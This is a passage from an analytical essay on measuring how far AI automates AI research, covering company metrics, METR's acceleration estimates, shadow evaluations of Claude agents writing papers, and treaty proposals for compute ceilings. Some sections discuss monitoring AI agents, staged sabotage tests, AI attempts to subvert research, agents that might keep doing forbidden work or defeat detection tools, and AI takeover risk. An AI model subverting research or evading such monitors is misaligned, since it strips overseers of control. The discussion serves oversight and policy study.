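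The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from frontier training runs, so this result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real runs 52 times as fast. Comparing models is more informative, since they all start with the same code. In less than a year, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person could do in a working day to far above it.

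Anthropic could have cited Opus 4's 3-fold score as modest evidence that the model wasn't about to take over research, but it can't cite a 52-fold score that way. The higher score still doesn't show that Claude could run a research programme, because Anthropic chose the goal and how to measure it.

Anthropic has also given a group of agents a less tightly defined problem, which was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

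Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project because the agents designed every experiment. Kirgis and colleagues classify it as an automatically scored task, because people chose the problem and the agents could check their progress against a numerical score. Both descriptions are fair, since the agents were free to choose their methods but didn't have to decide what would count as an answer.

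A third Anthropic test measures judgement directly. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

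The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, which made it easier for the model to do better. Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is still interesting, but on this evidence Claude was better at catching researchers' mistakes than at replacing their judgement.

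### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test without a fixed score, which they call a *shadow evaluation*. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers online. The agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper. The researchers behind the original paper, who had already spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the agent's version.

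One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when changes in the data have made a model for spreadsheet-like data less accurate. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. It could browse the web, delegate work to other agents, and ask AI reviewing tools for feedback.

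The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1. But the authors were impressed by the literature reviews, thought the initial ideas resembled their own, and found a few minor results interesting.

The agents also did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem without help. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

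Their research decisions were much worse. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, after small or artificial experiments. It then argued that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this a "huge leap" and a case of "proof by example".

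AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own final reviews still recommended rejection. Their papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread.

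The team repeated the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no original contribution. The failures don't seem to come from one model or one scaffold.

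Two papers are a very small sample, and there were only five runs even counting two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't simply report finding nothing, which may have encouraged weak negative results. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon. They published the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others could check their interpretation.

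The study also left out Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted its ability to do frontier AI research. The results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold for newer models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers.

### How often agents need help at work

AI companies can also look at how agents perform on the tasks their researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, including on longer tasks. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

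In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the intervention data, because a system can be useful and still need supervision. High-level planning was still a very small part of what OpenAI's agents did.

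Anthropic reports a higher level of independence. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person. Both companies use AI to judge success, and both sets of figures depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. Researchers probably keep the work that they expect an agent to get wrong.

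### Ruling the capability out

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult and subjective to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold. The model was already well past Anthropic's old checkpoint on METR's scale. Once a model passes the easy test, evaluators can no longer argue that it is safe because it fails that test, and they have to weigh many pieces of weaker evidence instead.

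A high score on an engineering test doesn't show that a model can do research. Opus 4.8 earned medals in almost three quarters of the Kaggle competitions, but it also wrote the two rejected papers. A high score also doesn't show that a model is still safely below the ceiling, even though the test covers only engineering. When models get nearly everything right, the test can't distinguish one that barely passes from one that is far better.

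The shadow evaluations don't rule out a dangerous speedup either, because partial automation can be enough to reach the ceiling. How much this matters depends on what AI progress consists of. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score. If Anthropic is right, a model could reach the ceiling even if no conference would accept its papers.

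Even for open-ended research, a reviewer would need many more than two failures to rule out the capability. If a model would succeed on a fraction p of research questions, its chance of failing all n questions in a test is (1−p)^n. The table shows the highest success rate consistent with failing all n, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming the questions are a fair sample.

| Questions attempted, all unsuccessfully | Highest success rate not ruled out |
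|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The calculation uses only the verdicts. The papers' very low scores and repeated faults make a 78% success rate far less plausible than it looks in the table. But even a low success rate might matter, because a developer can run an agent many times and keep the best result. A 10% success rate would be valuable to a developer that could recognise the good papers. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, so it might make a useful filter. But both papers were bad, so the reviewer might also reject good ones.

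At $3,000 each, 29 runs would use $87,000 of model credit. Even with the cost of experiments added, the total would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The runs could happen in parallel and finish well within a six-month review. It would be harder to find 29 strong unpublished papers whose authors are willing to share their questions and spend days marking an AI's attempt. Reviewers would need a new set of papers for every gate, since the old ones would be public by then.

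## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Reviewers who can't determine what a model can do can check whether research has already sped up. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, recommended that AI companies watch for acceleration by testing models on AI research, measuring how much more productive AI makes their staff, and tracking the pace of software progress. Test results are a leading indicator, and the other two are lagging indicators. Companies began publishing much more of this evidence in 2026, and in November of that year METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

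### Four quantities that sound alike

Reports about AI speeding up AI research often mix up the share of work that AI does, the productivity of individual researchers, the speed of research as a whole, and the rate at which models improve, even though a large change in one can produce only a small change in the next.

Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of a researcher's working time by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. Productivity then rises by a factor of

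1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work on a 100-hour project ten times as fast, that part takes 8 hours instead of 80. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, a speedup of about 3.6-fold. Even if AI did its part instantly, those 20 hours would remain, so the speedup could never exceed fivefold. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it once Claude was writing most of the company's code and human review of the code became a bottleneck.

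The formula can also test claims of large productivity gains. For a researcher to become 12 times as productive, AI must speed up tasks that used to take at least 92% of their working time.

The gain usually shrinks further between the researcher's work and the finished model. The next table applies the growth model and the compute formula described earlier to an 80% share. One column assumes a strong compute bottleneck and some duplicated effort (ρ = −1, λ = 0.7), and the other assumes a weak bottleneck and no duplication (ρ = −0.2, λ = 1). Both assume that growth in training compute normally accounts for half of model improvement and continues at its old rate.

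| Quantity | Strong compute bottleneck | Weak compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI does, instantly | 80% | 80% |
| Researcher productivity | 5x | 5x |
| Speed of research | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| Rate of model improvement | 1.2x | 1.5x |

A company could therefore truthfully report that AI does 80% of its research work while its models improve only a fifth faster.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work, which they don't. For this reason, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because nobody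 would have spent that long on it.

### What the companies count

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This figure is the share of production lines that the company can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

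Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of code written by AI is also becoming less useful as a measure, because it can't rise far above 80% or 90%, however much faster research becomes.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed,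 and a separate Claude judge rated the level of automation.

The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

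Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, so a task can move from AL3 to AL4 without getting any faster. If the 26% of tasks took 26% of researchers' time and Claude now did them instantly, the formula would give only a 1.35-fold speedup. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks.

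The steep rise may also exaggerate how quickly the work changed. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3, a modest improvement in Claude could move them all into AL4 within a few months, and the number of tasks at AL4 would jump even though each had changed only a little.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. A more generous AI judge would raise the index even if AI's role in the work had not changed. Inspectors could check for this fairly cheaply by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

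OpenAI's post on research acceleration covers more stages of the process. Bodkin and colleagues list its measures as productivity per contributor, the speed of experiments, researchers' use of coding agents, and success and intervention rates for tasks of different lengths. Of these, the speed of experiments is the closest to a measure of research speed, but a company can run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that neither company has proposed a level of any of these metrics at which it would limit its work.

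### Asking researchers, and timing them

The simplest way to measure productivity is to ask people. The fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

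The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model put themselves at around 12 times their unaided productivity on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. METR also noted that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

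A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives it reason to distrust such surveys. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

That trial used early-2025 tools, so it is almost no evidence of how useful AI is now, but it does show why self-reports need caution. Developers thought tasks had taken 0.8 times as long when they had taken 1.19 times as long, an error of about 1.5-fold. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold and their 12-fold gain about eightfold. The errors could easily be larger or smaller with tools that people have used for longer.

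METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and the raw results suggested a speedup. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. AI may help most on those tasks, so the experiment probably underestimated the speedup. Recruiting a control group gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

Even a perfect trial would measure only how long people take to finish separate tasks. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and that the argument overlooked how far research might accelerate before full automation. Reviewers have to look at the models to find out whether research has accelerated.

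### How long a doubling takes to show

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. Suppose the pace suddenly doubles to 30.

| Time since the doubling | Points gained at the normal rate | Points gained at double the rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 15 | 30 | 15 |

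After three months, the doubling has added only 3.75 points, less than a single unusual release can add. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog post on Claude Mythos Preview, estimates from a graph that this model scored about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The normal gain over two months is 2.5 points, so Mythos Preview was about 5.5 points above the trend. A doubling takes more than four months to add that much.

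Reviewers who saw such a jump couldn't tell from one model whether the rate of progress had doubled or one training run had gone very well. If it was a one-off, later models would stay about 5.5 points above the old trend, but if the rate had doubled, the gap would widen by another 1.25 points each month. Telling these apart takes several more releases, and a company deciding whether to train a bigger model may not want to wait for them.

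The measured speed-up also depends heavily on when the analyst assumes it began. Anthropic tested different start dates on its own version of the index, using the same scores each time. When the faster period started at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold increase. When it started one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than fourfold. With only a few models after the break, one strong release can change the slope greatly.

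The estimates settled slowly over the following months. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then reported 1.7 times. In November, METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

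The first outside estimate of the speedup therefore came more than a year after it began, and the estimate's uncertainty range still extended well below a factor of two. A scheme with reviews every six months could have held two before the estimate appeared.

METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express names three, whose training runs ended between July and October. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a one-time jump at Mythos but no other change in pace. Outside reviewers would therefore need internal models' scores as soon as those scores exist. Anthropic's publications may not be enough, since KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the company's public August risk report understated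 the acceleration.

### Finding the cause

A ceiling on AI research automation shouldn't take effect just because a company has bought more chips or had a good idea. But we can't tell what sped up AI progress from the trend alone, and the rate of progress has almost doubled before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found that scores on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

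Automated AI researchers can't have caused much of the near-doubling in the pace of AI progress. At Anthropic, Claude wrote only a few percent of the merged code in early 2025. A likelier cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. A ceiling triggered by any near-doubling could have stopped compute increases because of an ordinary, if very successful, change in training methods.

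The episode also makes it harder to choose a baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, most of which falls after Epoch's speedup. A comparison with the years before 2024 could show a much larger acceleration. But METR cautioned, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it should.

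In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster", primarily because it is getting better at building the next generation. He has access to Anthropic's internal data but isn't a neutral source. The September system card's more cautious finding doesn't contradict him, because progress can be much faster without its rate having doubled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, with access to information on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

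METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that estimate very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

These figures give an acceleration factor of roughly 1.6. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, then progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. The acceleration factor is 1.9 divided by 1.18. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's wider range and 2.1 at the top. All three estimates are too low if AI was already helping during the baseline period, as it probably was by 2025.

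The central figure is below the twofold acceleration in Anthropic's policy, but people who know the evidence well disagree about whether the company has reached that threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. He promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

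For a stepwise scheme, the implied speedup in software is more alarming than the overall speedup. METR found that training compute wasn't growing any faster, so the extra progress must have come from elsewhere. If compute and software had each supplied half of normal progress, software would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. If software efficiency normally triples each year, software improving at that faster rate would match a fourfold compute step in a little over five months, before a six-month review is over. This is a warning rather than a forecast, because a cap on compute might also slow software progress, and the index may not translate neatly into software efficiency.

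METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on everything else. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

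He may be right, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about the question that matters most. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models and credit for using them. It's also somewhat reassuring that, according to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. International inspectors could see the unredacted evidence without publishing it, but they would have to persuade governments to accept a stop based on evidence that most people couldn't examine.

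### Fourteen things to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) recommends using several metrics together because no single one is good enough. The table below groups the 14 it proposes by main purpose.

| Main purpose | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether AI could do the research | Tests of AI research skill; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks |
| How much research AI does in practice | Staff surveys; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and spread of their performance; how companies divide up compute; compute's share of research spending; lists of actions AI may take without approval |
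| How fast AI is improving | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance |
| Whether people can still oversee the work | Staged sabotage attempts; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects found later in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

A ceiling on acceleration requires measuring the overall pace of progress, and only the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of capability tracks that directly. Companies could repeat the measurement between major releases, so it might reveal a speedup sooner than an index of finished models. But they might have to train extra models to do it well, and the result wouldn't show whether AI had caused the improvement.

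The number of researchers at an AI company can be a misleading metric because it may not fall until most of the acceleration has already happened. Before full automation, AI can make each researcher more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until it no longer needs people.

How researchers spend their time could be a more useful measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests using software to record how much of the day they spend writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and checking its output. A large shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software couldn't record how hard people were thinking, and employees might reasonably object to having their screens monitored.

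The oversight metrics address a separate danger. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to check, making more mistakes, or leaving fewer people who understand the details. It can narrow the gap by becoming more reliable or by helping with the checking. The gap could therefore grow even if progress hasn't sped up.

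Anthropic's data show that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It made a billion or more decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

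These figures measure how much oversight takes place, but not whether it is enough. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behaviour. The paper therefore pairs counts of real incidents with staged sabotage attempts, whose number the testers know. According to the paper, some combinations of measures should also worry people more than any single one. For instance, if AI is taking part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in its work, the company is relying more on a system that is becoming less dependable.

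Many of these numbers would help a company's competitors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. It suggests starting with AI's role in major decisions, attempts to subvert research, how compute is divided and what share of spending goes to compute. For a ceiling, confidential reports from each company would be more useful than industry totals, which could hide rapid progress at a single company.

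### The trouble with a concrete line

Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of any such metric would indicate too much risk. The 14 metrics come without such thresholds, and many AI researchers doubt that good ones exist.

Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 AI researchers about red lines. By Bodkin and colleagues' count, 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear.

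Merged code is a very concrete measure, but Claude could write all of Anthropic's code without causing an intelligence explosion, because compute or human judgement could still hold research back. METR's estimate is much closer to the real concern, but it required 11 weeks of access and produced a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes both a modest improvement and an emergency.

Companies would also adapt to a specific threshold. If governments banned further increases in training compute once AI wrote 90% of a company's merged code, engineers could retype some of Claude's work and submit it as their own. The measured share would fall while research continued at the same speed. Companies would find it harder to hide a rise in the capabilities of finished models, provided inspectors could test all of them, but inspectors would see that rise months after research had sped up.

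## What a ceiling would have to restrict and what would trigger it

If reviewers find that the model trained at 1.6×10^26 FLOP has reached the ceiling and refuse the step to 6.4×10^26, the developer still has the model and all its chips. It can run thousands of copies of the model as researchers, so the software progress that the ceiling was supposed to prevent continues under the old cap.

Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone trains such a model, partly for this reason. They argue that once it exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, which takes more invasive monitoring. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether someone is training a new model, but much less easily whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. A ceiling in a stepwise scheme takes effect only when this harder monitoring is already needed, because reviewers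 can't find that a model is too capable until a developer has trained it.

### What has to stop besides larger training runs

A working ceiling would need at least the restrictions in this table.

| Restriction | What a developer could do without it | How inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Train a stronger model | Count chips and monitor power use and network traffic |
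| Use of the model for AI research | Improve software under the old compute cap | Read logs of what the model does |
| Compute for experiments | Test large numbers of new ideas in small training runs | Audit how the company divides its computing |
| Internal deployment | Use a model for months before outsiders know about it | Test every model when training ends, or earlier |

Large training runs are the easiest to check. Scher and colleagues propose moving every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) into a facility that inspectors monitor. They estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a secret run that exceeded the 1.6×10^26 FLOP cap within six months would need more than 10,000 H100s. They think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of that size.

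A developer could also make its existing model more capable through further training, such as reinforcement learning, without starting a new large run. A ceiling would therefore need a separate limit on this training.

Stopping the model from doing research is harder. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could install cables too slow for training but fast enough to run the model. This wouldn't prevent AI research, because the chips do much the same calculations whether a model is designing a training method or answering a customer's question. Inspectors would have to read what the model wrote. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems to help with this kind of audit, since inspectors can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards to protect the company's secrets.

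A cap on the size of individual training runs would not restrict experiments, because each one can be far below the cap. A thousand runs at 10^23 FLOP use as much compute as one run at 10^26, so an agreement would have to limit the total compute used for experiments.

Internal deployment needs its own rule because governments have mostly looked at models before public release. In 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* found no mechanism for the American and British AI institutes to track models that companies used only for their own research. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that weren't public. The restriction should probably begin before training ends. In Scher's draft, inspectors can ask for copies of a partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

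The restrictions would also have to bind the AI, because a company could in good faith tell its agents to stop doing research and some of them might carry on. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends tools that detect unauthorised training runs and large amounts of unexplained computing, and that still work if an AI agent tries to defeat them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed draft of such restrictions, including the text of a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as well as further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people had downloaded many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them.

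The draft also directly restricts research on training methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Officials would classify each activity as banned or allowed under monitoring. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. In the monitored range, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the training code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

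To check all this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. But these methods are designed for human researchers. If a model can do the work, a company needs fewer people, and governments have fewer to interview.

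The draft's compute limit is ten times lower than the starting cap in the example scheme, so every step in that scheme would be illegal under the draft. MIRI says in its explanation of the thresholds that "nobody knows how many FLOP" it takes to train an automated AI researcher or a superintelligence. It describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

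Developers have *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a model's error on test data falls as training compute grows. But that error is an imprecise guide to a model's ability to do research, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks reliable predictions might become possible if a halt actually froze both. This would help a stepwise scheme, since reviewers could use the results of each step to forecast the next. They still couldn't say in advance how many FLOP a model would need to reach the ceiling.

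The draft lets the head of its technical body change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and both the United States and China have a veto. A ceiling could work the same way: inspectors could order a temporary stop, with a political decision to follow within a month.

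### Slowing research by other means

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow AI research inside the United States. It says that most of them would also suit an international agreement.

The simplest restriction is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. They could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data, and people could keep looking for cheaper ways to run the models.

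Under the second option, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The project thinks regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so it would require companies to publish the results and almost all of the code from the safety share. If a company used this share to build better models, its competitors could then use the work it had paid for.

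Governments could adopt this option without first settling the argument over compute bottlenecks, an advantage the project doesn't discuss. Suppose AI does all the research, and capabilities work takes half of a company's computing. Cutting that share to 5% would reduce both the number of AI researchers and the compute for their experiments tenfold. In the formula for research effort given earlier, a tenfold cut in both inputs reduces effort tenfold whatever the value of ρ.

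The real reduction would be smaller, at fivefold, because the project assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing. More chips and better software would then gradually cancel out this reduction. The project itself criticises fixed shares because most of the extra time comes early, when models are relatively weak, and it would prefer to have that time later.

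The third option is to make companies wait about nine months before using a new model in AI research. If the speedup from AI would otherwise double every year, using nine-month-old models would reduce a threefold speedup to about 1.8-fold. If it would double every six months, the delay would remove almost all of the threefold speedup. The delay therefore slows research most when research is accelerating fastest. It would be a poor ceiling by itself, because companies could legally use a model that had reached the ceiling after waiting nine months. The project mentions a permanent version, in which companies could never do AI research with models above a fixed capability level. According to the project, a single country could adopt this only if the level were fairly high.

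The project considers the fourth option the best if governments can carry it out well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for a year and the risks were independent, the total risk would be about 30%. The project acknowledges that 1% a month is enormously high. In the project's example, which uses purely illustrative numbers, assessors put the risk of AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% under this rule. This option could reward a company for choosing a safer design, which a compute limit can't do. But it depends on estimates that nobody can check against experience, and the companies will try hard to persuade the people who make them.

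Amodei has also proposed capability checkpoints. Bodkin and colleagues note that none of these pacing ideas requires companies to show that their staff understand the work.

### What would trigger the restrictions

Tom Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Forethought, 2025) makes one of the few numerical proposals. Davidson considers AI extremely dangerous once it could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. A company that used to halve the compute needed for a given capability every twelve months would then do so every four, an eightfold gain in a year. He thinks this would probably require AI to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks.

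Davidson wants companies to pause before a threefold speedup, at either of two warning signs, unless they already have strong protections against theft, sabotage and reckless decisions. The first sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger a pause. The second sign is one year's worth of progress in six months, if AI is very likely to be the cause. Companies would measure progress every two months.

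The other warning sign is a test result, in case progress speeds up too suddenly for the measurements to catch. A company might give its model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model that can't do at least five won't speed up research much. If the model can do five, the company pauses and lets a few employees use it in a controlled trial. Davidson calls this a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

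*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, who agreed on two thresholds. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. This definition is clever because managers can probably tell whether their company meets it without measuring the pace of progress.

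The threshold is also fairly low. If λ is 0.7, losing half the staff slows research by a factor of 1.6 with no compute bottleneck, and 1.3 with a strong one, so AI only has to make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast to reach the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in March 2026, so the company may well have reached it already, even if they exaggerated.

A company reaches the second threshold when AI agents can improve themselves or other AI systems until those systems could cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. The agents must be able to do this within about a year, with help from only a handful of people. They may use up to 100 times the training compute of a frontier developer, which seems high for a definition that requires them to use "little compute". A developer under an international cap couldn't use nearly that much,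 so a treaty would need a lower limit.

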